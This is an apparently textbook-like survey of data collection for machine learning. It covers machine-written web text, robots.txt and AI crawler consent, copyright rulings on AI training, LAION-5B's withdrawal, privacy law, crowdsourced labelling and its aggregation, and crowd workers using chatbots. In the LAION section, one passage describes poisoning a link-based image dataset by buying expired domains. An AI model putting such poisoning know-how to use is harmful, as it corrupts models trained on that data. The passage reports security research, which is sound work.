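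Correcting for a detector's errors can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a detector catches half of all machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If it flags 10% of a sample, about 18% of the sample is actually machine-written.

The two studies also counted different pages. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which raises the machine-written share if people wrote most of the short pages. Since 58% of captures were long enough to count, this exclusion could raise the share from 10% to 17% at most, which doesn't explain the whole gap. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the correction and from how each team prepared the text. The higher estimate is the better guide to how much machine-written text a pipeline will collect, because it allows for what detectors miss and most pipelines discard very short pages anyway.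 However, it assumes that detectors miss about as much on the real web as they do in tests.

Both studies found that the text was most common on commercial sites and rare on university and government sites.

| Type of site | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, English, 2026 average |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
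| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by PageRank, which measures how many other sites link to a site and how well linked those other sites are. The estimated share was 27.5% among the least connected sites and 11.6% among the best connected, so keeping only well-linked sites might reduce it. When DataComp-LM tested a PageRank filter, keeping the top 20% of pages lowered the score from 27.5 to 26.1. But that test used crawls from before 2023, when there was little machine-written text to avoid.

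Older datasets are much less affected. DataComp-LM contains only pages crawled before 2023, and FineWeb, CuraWeb and the web part of Olmo 3 contain nothing crawled after 2024. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply a share of about 11% in January 2025, and these datasets also draw on many earlier snapshots. The share has since risen by about 8 percentage points a year, so a new dataset made from the latest crawls would contain far more.

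Quality filters might make this worse. The best classifier in DataComp-LM was trained on instructions and answers written mostly by language models, so it may well give higher scores to pages that sound like a chatbot.

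## Permission, copyright and personal data in web scraping

A scraped document usually comes with a web address and a date, but no record that anyone agreed to its use, because the server sends pages to a crawler as it would to any visitor. At least three people may have a say in how the document is used: the site's operator, the author of the text or picture, and anyone who appears in it. When a guest posts a wedding photograph on a forum, the forum's operator decides whether crawlers may visit, the photographer usually owns the copyright, and in many countries the couple have rights over their personal data.

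### How owners state their wishes

The oldest signal is robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. The format dates from the mid-1990s and became a formal internet standard in 2022. Each entry names a crawler and lists the parts of the site that it should avoid. These two lines ask GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, to stay away from the whole site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
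```

A well-behaved crawler downloads robots.txt first, looks for its own name and follows the rules beneath it. Rules under an asterisk apply to every crawler the file doesn't name. The file can't enforce these rules, because the server will still send pages to a crawler that ignores them, and a crawler can give a false name. Late in 2025, the US judge Sidney Stein compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign when he dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had circumvented an access control by disregarding the file.

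The robots.txt standard has no field for specifying how collected pages may be used. Site owners can only block crawlers by name, so to block a particular use they have to know which crawlers to name and hope that each one collects pages for a single purpose. Google offers a partial workaround called Google-Extended, a name that belongs to no crawler. An owner who blocks it tells Google not to train its Gemini models on pages collected by the ordinary search crawler.

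*Terms of service* can set more exact rules, such as permitting search engines but forbidding AI training, or forbidding anyone to use the content in a competing product. But they are written for people, and most crawlers never process them. US law is also unclear about when they bind a visitor who never clicked "I agree". In 2022, a judge ruled that the data company hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping. In 2024, another judge ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit the company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out.

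A *licence* applies to a work rather than a site. Creative Commons licences, for example, let anyone copy a work on conditions such as naming the author. A licence is the clearest form of recorded permission, but it is invalid if the uploader had no right to grant it. People who build one dataset from another also often lose track of the licences.

Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone may copy works for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, if they have lawful access to the works and the rights holder has not expressly reserved that right. For online material, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of a proper reservation. A line in robots.txt that is only a request elsewhere may therefore decide whether a copy is legal in the EU, although courts have not settled which formats count. Rights holders cannot opt out of a separate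 exception for scientific research by universities and similar bodies. The UK's exception covers only non-commercial research.

### The rise in restrictions

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly website owners began to use these signals against AI developers. They took two samples of the sites behind the open text datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. One combined the 2,000 sites that supplied the most tokens to each dataset, about 3,950 in all. The other was a random 10,000 of the 10.1 million sites that appear in all three. For each site, they used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to collect monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service covering January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt barred at least one crawler belonging to an AI developer or a web archive from the whole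 site.

Robots.txt files restricted about 1% of all tokens in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% in April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The rise began directly after OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot and Google-Extended, which site owners could block by name. The share rose most on news sites, from 3% to nearly 45%. Terms of service were more restrictive, limiting data use in some way for 45% to 55% of tokens, and they often conflicted with the same site's robots.txt.

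Site owners also restricted some organisations' crawlers much more than others. The table shows the share of tokens from C4's largest sites that each organisation's crawlers could not collect in April 2024 if they obeyed robots.txt.

| Organisation | Restricted tokens |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google, for AI | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
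| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
| Google Search | 1.0% |

At least 12.6% of these tokens came from sites that blocked OpenAI's crawler but allowed Common Crawl's. OpenAI could still get content from these sites through Common Crawl's archive, which anyone can download. Some owners may have meant to allow Common Crawl, but others had probably never heard of it.

The restricted tokens were still in the datasets. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, years before most of these rules existed, and a new rule does not affect copies already made. The audit estimates what a developer would lose by repeating the crawl in 2024 and obeying every rule. Longpre and colleagues also declined to treat the earlier lack of rules as consent.

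Restrictions have kept spreading since then, especially in news. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler by May 2025, up from 23% in September 2023. Only 9.1% of misinformation sites did so. A crawler that obeys these restrictions therefore loses a much larger share of reputable news than of misinformation, so consent also affects data quality. Some businesses, however, want chatbots to know about them. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a study of start-ups' websites, cites research in which new restrictions slowed after the first surge and a small but growing number of sites explicitly invited AI crawlers.

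### Whether crawlers obey

Evidence on whether crawlers obey robots.txt is mixed, partly because studies test different bots. *Is Misinformation More Open?* cites one study in which the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt and another in which AI bots complied only moderately. Some apparent violations in the second study came from impostors using a known crawler's name. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* describes a third study, in which researchers put controlled robots.txt files on their own servers and found that compliance depended on the type of bot.

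TollBit, a company that charges crawlers on behalf of publishers, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests to its customers' sites broke robots.txt rules in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% two quarters earlier. TollBit profits when publishers worry about this, but it sees traffic that academics cannot. Many of those requests fetch a page to answer a user's question, not to collect training data. Some bot operators argue that such a visit is like a person opening the page in a browser, so robots.txt should not apply.

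### Charging for crawls

Site owners long tolerated search crawlers because search engines sent them visitors. Chatbots and AI summaries weaken that incentive. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. Users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did, but the study does not show that the summaries caused the difference.

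Newer schemes are meant to compensate site owners for lost visitors, or at least let them state their wishes more precisely. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, lets customers add a line to robots.txt with separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training. Crawlers can ignore these preferences, but Cloudflare's "pay per crawl" system, which it began testing in July 2025, can block them. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server replies with a "payment required" code and a price. If the crawler repeats the request with an agreement to pay, Cloudflare sends the page, charges the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site. Really Simple Licensing, a standard backed by Reddit, Yahoo and other publishers, lets a site publish its prices and licence terms in a form that software can process.

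*terms.txt*, which proposes another protocol for consent and payment, argues that robots.txt cannot serve as a licensing system because it only lets a site state a preference. Payment schemes work only on crawlers that identify themselves honestly or that the site can detect and block. They also pay the site's operator, who may not be the person who wrote the text.

### What the courts have decided

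Developers copy a work when they download it, when they store it and when they train on it. Several judges have ruled on these acts separately, so a developer can win the claim over training and still owe money for how it obtained the copies.

| Case | Latest decision | On training | On other copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (US) | District court, June 2025; final settlement, July 2026 | Fair use | Keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use |
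| *Kadrey v. Meta* (US) | District court, June 2025 | Fair use on the evidence in this case | The judge weighed the pirate downloads together with the training |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (US) | Appeals court, September 2026 | Not fair use | No separate ruling |
| *In re OpenAI* (US) | Awaiting a ruling in November 2026 | Undecided | Undecided |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (UK) | High Court, November 2025 | No ruling, as Getty dropped this claim | The model was not an "infringing copy" |
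| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Germany) | Munich Regional Court, November 2025 | Memorised lyrics in a model infringe copyright | Lyrics in the chatbot's answers infringe it too |
| *Kneschke v. LAION* (Germany) | Hamburg appeal court, December 2025 | Not at issue | Downloading a photograph to build a dataset was lawful |
| *Like Company v. Google* (EU) | Adviser's opinion, November 2026 | The adviser considers the question inadmissible | Answers based on retrieved articles can infringe publishers' rights |

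#### United States

US law permits some copying without permission as *fair use*. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A *transformative* use, which gives the work a new purpose or character, counts in the copier's favour.

In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup found that training a chatbot on books was highly transformative. He also accepted that Anthropic could buy and scan printed books. But Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites and kept them in a central library, and he held that the later training did not excuse this. The company settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of the books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).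 Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge who gave final approval rejected objections that the sum was too small. The settlement compensates for piracy. The finding that training was fair use still stands, but it does not bind other courts.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, Meta, in *Kadrey*, but on much narrower grounds. According to Contreras (2026), Chhabria thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in most cases, because a model can flood the market with similar works and so weaken people's incentive to create. Meta won because the authors had produced little evidence of this harm. Alsup had rejected the same argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well creates competition for authors. The judges therefore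 disagree on whether copyright protects authors from competing works that don't copy theirs.

*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) is the first US appeals court decision on AI training. Ross Intelligence built a legal search engine, and its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, many based on "headnotes", the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. The court found that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, to compete directly with Westlaw. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), Ross's main defence was that users never saw the headnotes, but the judges considered what the finished product did, which was to help people find relevant law, as Westlaw does. Ross could have written its questions from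 ten million free court opinions, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

Ross's system only returned passages from existing court opinions, so the decision does not settle the question for chatbots. But it weakens any argument that training is transformative solely because no human reads the copies. Developers of general chatbots can still argue that their products serve many purposes the original works did not.

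The largest pending case combines a dozen lawsuits by authors and news publishers, including The New York Times, against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides have asked Judge Stein to rule without a trial. The publishers say 10.8 million works are at issue, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). On 6 November, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

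OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works and do not reproduce them. They say a model extracts facts and patterns of language, which nobody owns, and its answers are new. Developers also argue that nobody could negotiate with every author across billions of web pages, so a duty to license everything would leave training to the few companies that could pay. The US Justice Department has sided with them, telling the court that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

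The publishers answer that developers copied whole works for profit and built products that compete with them. They can also cite the licences that OpenAI has bought from other news organisations as evidence that a licensing market exists and that unpaid copying damages it. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that in October the publishers also told the court they had given no implied licence. This matters for robots.txt because in 2006 a US court found that an author had implicitly licensed Google to show stored copies of his pages, since he knew how to opt out and chose not to. That reasoning is harder to apply to articles that were crawled before AI developers had announced any crawler names for publishers to block.

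#### United Kingdom and European Union

Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London, but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. It also argued that the finished model was itself an illegal copy that Stability had imported. The High Court rejected this argument because the model did not store any of Getty's pictures, and Getty got permission to appeal on this point.

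A week later, the Munich court reached the opposite result for a language model. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs. The court concluded that the model contained copies of the lyrics, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover the copies because they went beyond what analysis requires. OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering an appeal. The two rulings differ in evidence as well as law. The Munich court had evidence that the model could reproduce particular works, while the London court accepted that the model in its case contained none.

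*Like Company v. Google* is the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. A Hungarian publisher complained that Google had used its articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. In *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the court's adviser, Maciej Szpunar, recommended that it decline to answer the legal questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained on these articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

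Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, nevertheless analysed training in case the judges choose to answer, though his opinion does not bind them. He concluded that training involves acts of reproduction. He also found that it meets two conditions required of any copyright exception, because it neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harms rights holders. This reasoning favours developers who respect opt-outs. He was stricter about chatbots that retrieve articles to answer questions. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that scraping past a paywall can infringe publishers' rights, as can an answer that lets the user skip the article.

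### LAION-5B: a dataset made of links

LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in March 2022. It contained 5.85 billion entries from Common Crawl, each with a caption, a link to an image on the web and a few automatic scores, such as the probability that the image was unsafe. The dataset contained no images, so users ran a program to download them from the links. Leaving the images out kept the files manageable and meant that LAION was not distributing other people's photographs.

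LAION still had to download each image temporarily to check that it matched its caption. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over one such copy, taken in 2021 from a stock photo agency whose terms prohibited automated downloading. The Hamburg appeal court held that the exception for scientific research covered LAION. It held that the general exception for text and data mining also applied, because the agency had stated its objection in ordinary prose, which was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021. Software can now interpret such a sentence easily, so a court might decide differently about a recent copy.

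In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. Because possessing such images is a crime, he could not download the dataset's images and inspect them. He selected links that LAION's own software had scored as probably unsafe and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He also searched for entries similar to the matches. He found 3,226 suspected entries, many of which outside organisations confirmed. The count was a minimum, since fingerprint matching only detects images that someone has already identified.

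LAION withdrew the dataset within days, leaving researchers who wanted to check published results without an official version for eight months. In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. Anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new release and delete the same entries. But LAION could not recall images that others had already downloaded, or change models such as Stable Diffusion that developers had trained on parts of the original.

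Even without a withdrawal, a dataset of links decays. Pew Research Center found that a quarter of the web pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 had disappeared by October 2023. Two teams that download LAION-5B a year apart therefore get different images under the same dataset name, and the losses are not random, because whole sites close at once. The content behind a link can also be replaced. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that, for about $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, LAION-5B's smaller predecessor. Publishing a fingerprint of each image lets users detect replacements but not recover missing images.

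An archive of the images themselves would solve this problem, but it would also preserve pictures that people have since taken down. If the dataset stores only links, deleting a photograph from a website at least removes it from future downloads.

### Privacy law

In 2024, Human Rights Watch checked less than 0.0001% of the images in LAION-5B and found 170 photographs of Brazilian children. Some captions or web addresses gave the child's name. LAION removed the links that Human Rights Watch reported. The families had mostly posted these pictures on personal blogs or video sites for a small audience, and had no control over those sites' robots.txt files.

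Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information about an identifiable person remains personal data after it is published online, so anyone who collects it needs a legal basis. Developers cannot ask millions of strangers for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests". This basis requires a lawful purpose, a real need for the data, and a judgement that people's rights do not outweigh the developer's interest. In December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities said that it could work for AI training, depending on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way and on what the developer did to protect them. Useful measures include skipping sensitive sites, removing names and contact details, and offering an opt-out before training.

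Several duties remain difficult to meet at scale. The GDPR generally requires developers to tell people that they have their data, unless this would take disproportionate effort. Information about health, religion or sexuality has extra protection, and a general crawl will inevitably include some. People can also ask for erasure, but removing a fact that a model has learned is much harder than deleting a row from a dataset. Developers argue that they want patterns of language, not information about particular individuals. Privacy regulators reply that models sometimes reproduce personal details anyway, and that people cannot object to data collection they don't know about.

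The argument about patterns does not help a company whose product identifies people. Clearview AI scraped more than 30 billion photographs to build a face search engine for police forces, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no customers or offices in the EU and was not subject to the GDPR. The US has no general federal privacy law, and California's privacy law exempts much publicly available information. But Illinois requires companies to get consent before scanning someone's face, and in 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave people in Clearview's database a claim to 23% of the company's value.

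## Crowdsourcing data and labels

Unlike scraping, crowdsourcing lets a team ask for exactly what it needs, such as a photograph of a teapot lying on its side. But the team has to explain the task to strangers, give them a reason to do it and work out how far to trust their answers.

### The steps of a project

Suppose a factory wants labels for 10,000 photographs of gears, some of which have defects. A typical project would run as follows.

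1. The team designs the task. It writes instructions, with examples of marks that count as defects and marks that don't, and decides how many workers will see each photograph.
2. It recruits workers, usually through Mechanical Turk or a similar marketplace such as Prolific, which caters to academic research. Both let the team select workers by country and past record. For the survey in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), participants had to live in the US and have an approval rate above 98% on earlier jobs.
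3. It runs a pilot with a few dozen photographs to find out where workers misread the instructions.
4. Workers take a short qualification test with known answers, and those who pass can start.
5. The platform hands out the photographs in small batches, and the team's software records each answer with the worker's ID and the time taken.
6. The team checks the work as it arrives. A common method is to mix in "gold" items, which an expert has already labelled, and see who gets them wrong.
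7. It combines the answers for each photograph into one label.
8. It approves or rejects each worker's submissions, and the platform pays for the approved ones. On Mechanical Turk, a rejection costs the worker the fee and lowers the approval rate that future clients will see.

Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, advise going through the whole cycle quickly once, because some mistakes only show up late. They give the example of a team that forgets to ask participants to sign a consent agreement and then cannot use any of the data.

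### Crowds that create instances

Gear labelling needs a crowd only for the labels. In other projects, the crowd makes the recordings, photographs or sentences as well.

For EPIC-KITCHENS, volunteers wore a head-mounted camera whenever they entered their kitchens over at least three consecutive days, recording 55 hours of unscripted cooking and washing-up. Each volunteer then watched the footage and described their actions aloud, since they knew best what they had been doing. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk transcribed these descriptions and did the slow work of marking where each action began and ended.

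Common Voice, a speech collection that Mozilla started in 2017, uses volunteers both to record speech and to check it. One volunteer reads a sentence aloud, and others listen and vote on whether the recording matches the text. The recording is accepted or rejected once two volunteers agree. Since the text exists before the recording, nobody needs to transcribe it, and the method has spread to more than 100 languages. However, people read aloud differently from how they talk. The project also can't choose its volunteers, and among English speakers who state their gender, men far outnumber women.

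### How instructions shape the data

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), from 2015, contains about 570,000 pairs of sentences for teaching models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the caption of a photograph, such as "A man plays guitar on a street corner", but not the photograph itself. For each caption, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

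In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. Nobody can tell whether "A man is asleep" is false without knowing what the man was doing, but the classifier still chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common one.

The classifier could do this because thousands of workers had found the same shortcuts. To write a false sentence, they often added "nobody" or "no", or put the person to sleep. To write a true one, they replaced a detail with something more general, such as "outdoors". For the middle category, they added an unsupported motive or adjective. When Gururangan and colleagues removed the test pairs that their classifier had solved, the accuracy of three leading models fell from 85–87% to 69–73%, which shows that part of the models' original scores came from these shortcuts.

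Hiring more workers would not have helped, because new workers would probably have taken the same shortcuts. ObjectNet, a 2019 collection of photographs for testing image classifiers, avoided a similar problem by giving workers less choice. Andrei Barbu and colleagues wanted to avoid the tidy, front-on views that fill search results, so they asked Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. For each photograph, their software randomly chose the room, the object's orientation and the camera angle. A worker might have to lay a teapot on its side on the bathroom floor and photograph it from above.

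The team kept 50,000 of about 96,000 photographs for ObjectNet, covering 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, models trained on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet's own test images. Ali Borji showed in 2021 that cropping the photographs to the object recovered 10 to 15 points, so clutter and small objects contribute to the drop as well as unusual viewpoints. ObjectNet is limited to things that people keep at home and can move.

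Zhao and colleagues warn that keeping only the items on which checkers agree tends to exclude unusual examples. A teapot seen from below is harder to recognise, so it gets more "no" votes, and later checks can therefore remove the kind of picture that ObjectNet was meant to supply.

### Combining several workers' labels

Most labelling projects ask several people to label each item and take the majority answer. Suppose each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. With three workers, the majority is right if all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which adds up to 89.6% of the time.

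Much of this gain disappears if workers make the same mistakes. Suppose a shadow looks like a crack in 10% of the photographs, and every worker mislabels those photographs. If each worker is still right 80% of the time overall, they must be right on 88.9% of the other photographs. The table compares this case with independent mistakes and with mistakes that all workers share.

| Workers per item | Independent mistakes | 10% of items fool everyone | All mistakes shared |
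|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 80% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 90% | 80% |

With shared mistakes, better instructions or a better photograph are worth more than extra votes.

#### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

A majority vote on labels gives a careless worker as much influence as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each person is without knowing any of the right answers. They tried it on several anaesthetists' judgements of whether patients were fit for surgery.

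1. The program takes the share of votes for each label as a first guess at the truth. A gear with two votes out of three for "defective" is defective with probability 0.67.
2. Treating these guesses as correct, it works out each worker's error rates: how often the worker calls a defective gear fine, and how often a fine gear defective. It also estimates what share of all gears are defective.
3. It uses the error rates to recalculate the probabilities for each gear, so that reliable workers count for more.
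4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is *j* is proportional to

**p_j × e_1 × e_2 × … × e_n**

Here p_j is the estimated share of items with label *j*, and e_k is the probability of worker *k*'s answer if the true label is *j*.

Suppose half of all gears are defective, worker A is right 90% of the time, and workers B and C are right 60% of the time. A calls a gear defective, but B and C call it fine. The product for "defective" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072, and for "fine" it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability of a defect is therefore 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018), or 80%, even though most of the workers called the gear fine.

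The method can even use answers from a worker who consistently mixes up two labels, because the error rates show which answer the worker probably meant. But it needs a fair number of answers from each person, and it assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. If most of them mistake the same shadow for a crack, the method labels it a crack and lowers the estimated accuracy of the few who were right. Gold items can reveal this problem if some of them show the misleading shadow.

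### Measuring agreement

Teams often cite agreement between workers as evidence of label quality, but the simple percentage of items on which workers agree is misleading when one label is much more common than the others.

| | B says defective | B says fine |
|---|---|---|
| A says defective | 10 | 5 |
| A says fine | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90 gears. But each of them calls 85% of gears fine, so they would often agree even if they answered at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

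**κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)**

The observed agreement p_o is 0.90. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745. Kappa is therefore 0.155 / 0.255 = 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each worker had called half the gears defective and they had still agreed on 90, p_e would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.80. The same percentage agreement can therefore give quite different kappas, so a fixed pass mark makes little sense across datasets.

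Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two people, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles ratings on a scale and missing answers. In a study by Xu and Malkin, two researchers rated survey answers for signs of a chatbot. Their alpha was 0.72 for whether a chatbot had written the answers but only 0.47 for how detailed the answers were, although Xu and Malkin had expected detail to be the more objective question.

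None of these statistics measures accuracy. Two workers who both mistake shadows for cracks can have a kappa of 1.

### When disagreement is real

Majority voting and the Dawid–Skene algorithm both assume that each item has one true label. This is reasonable for deciding whether a gear is cracked, but many questions about language have no single answer. Of the SNLI sentence pairs that five people labelled, only 58% received the same label from all five.

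Some disagreement between annotators comes from carelessness, which more labels would outweigh. To find out how much, Yixin Nie and colleagues collected 100 labels for each of more than 4,600 examples from SNLI and two similar datasets in 2020. Annotators still disagreed on many examples. Models were nearly perfect on the examples where people agreed and barely better than guessing where they did not, so much of the models' apparent weakness came from uncertainty about the correct answers.

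Annotators' disagreements can also follow their backgrounds. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that people who held more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A majority label for "toxic" therefore depends on who signed up for the task. The Dawid–Skene algorithm would make this worse by treating annotators who consistently disagree with the majority as unreliable.

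The simplest way to preserve disagreement among workers is to publish every worker's answer, with some information about the workers if they consent, so that later users can decide how to combine the answers. But this also preserves mistakes. Showing some items to the same worker again a few days later can help distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion, because someone who was guessing will often change their answer, while someone with a different opinion will usually repeat it.

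### Workers who use chatbots

All these methods assume that the answers come from people. Since the release of ChatGPT, workers have been able to paste a task into a chatbot and submit its answer. Researchers have tried four main ways of measuring how often this happens.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarise a medical abstract (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an older study and new ones from ChatGPT, then applied it to the workers' submissions. It labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific a few weeks later (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023).

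*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records to find people who had pasted text or pressed too few keys to have typed their answers. Xu and Malkin looked for people who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, and also asked participants directly.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least once a week. They then used a language model to identify chats that had supplied an answer during a study. The model's labels agreed with human annotators' labels with a kappa of 0.76.

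| Study | When | Platform | Task | Share with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | 46 summaries | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | July 2023 | Prolific | 168 summaries | 33–35% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | May–July 2025 | Prolific | Three studies, 928 people | about 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific | Short survey, 50 people | 8% |
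| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Same survey, 49 people | 83.7% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | December 2022–February 2026 | Prolific | 712,930 submissions of all kinds | 1.0% |

Much of the spread comes from differences between tasks. Summarising an abstract is tedious work that a chatbot can do easily. The 1% is an average over more than 127,000 studies, many of which presumably gave workers little reason to use a chatbot. A team that asks a crowd to write text should therefore expect a rate well above 1%. Sehgal and colleagues also didn't count help from other chatbots, which most of their participants used too, though choosing weekly ChatGPT users may have raised the figure.

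The platform matters too. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so some of them may have been working together or running several accounts. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory found signs of chatbot use, such as the answer "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", in up to 45% of submissions.

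Surveys that ask whether workers have *ever* used AI produce larger numbers than measures of how many submissions involved it. In one survey described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used a language model in some of their survey work. Among the workers whose chats Sehgal and colleagues could see, 68% had used one at least once, but 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

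#### What chatbot answers do to a dataset

A chatbot's answer can be better than a worker's own. On Prolific, the summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others, but they were much more alike. That might not matter to a team that only wants good summaries, although it could get them more cheaply from the chatbot itself. The problem is serious when a team wants to know how people write or what they think. For one question in Xu and Malkin's survey about drones, 30% of the answers not suspected of being AI-generated included a request for the operator to delete personal data, compared with only 11% of the suspected ones.

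Labels are affected as well as text. Just over half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included a choice, a rating or an exact answer. If a team uses such labels to test a language model, it may partly be comparing the model with another model. The provenance record will also wrongly list the labels as human.

#### Countermeasures

Veselovsky and colleagues tested two deterrents to AI use on 720 Prolific workers, randomly divided into nine groups. They asked some workers, directly or indirectly, not to use AI, and made copying harder for others. The table shows the classifier's estimate of AI use in each group.

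| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Asking crowd workers not to use AI and making it harder to use nearly halved their AI use. But the request seemed to lower the quality of the summaries that workers wrote themselves, which kept fewer keywords. Showing text as an image is a weaker obstacle now that chatbots read images easily.

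In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI use on Prolific fell from four cases in 50 to none when participants were asked not to use AI and promised not to, but a difference this small could be due to chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but the rate was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of participants gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Disabling copy and paste also removes the best clue for detecting AI use. Xu and Malkin therefore recommend leaving it on and recording when participants use it.

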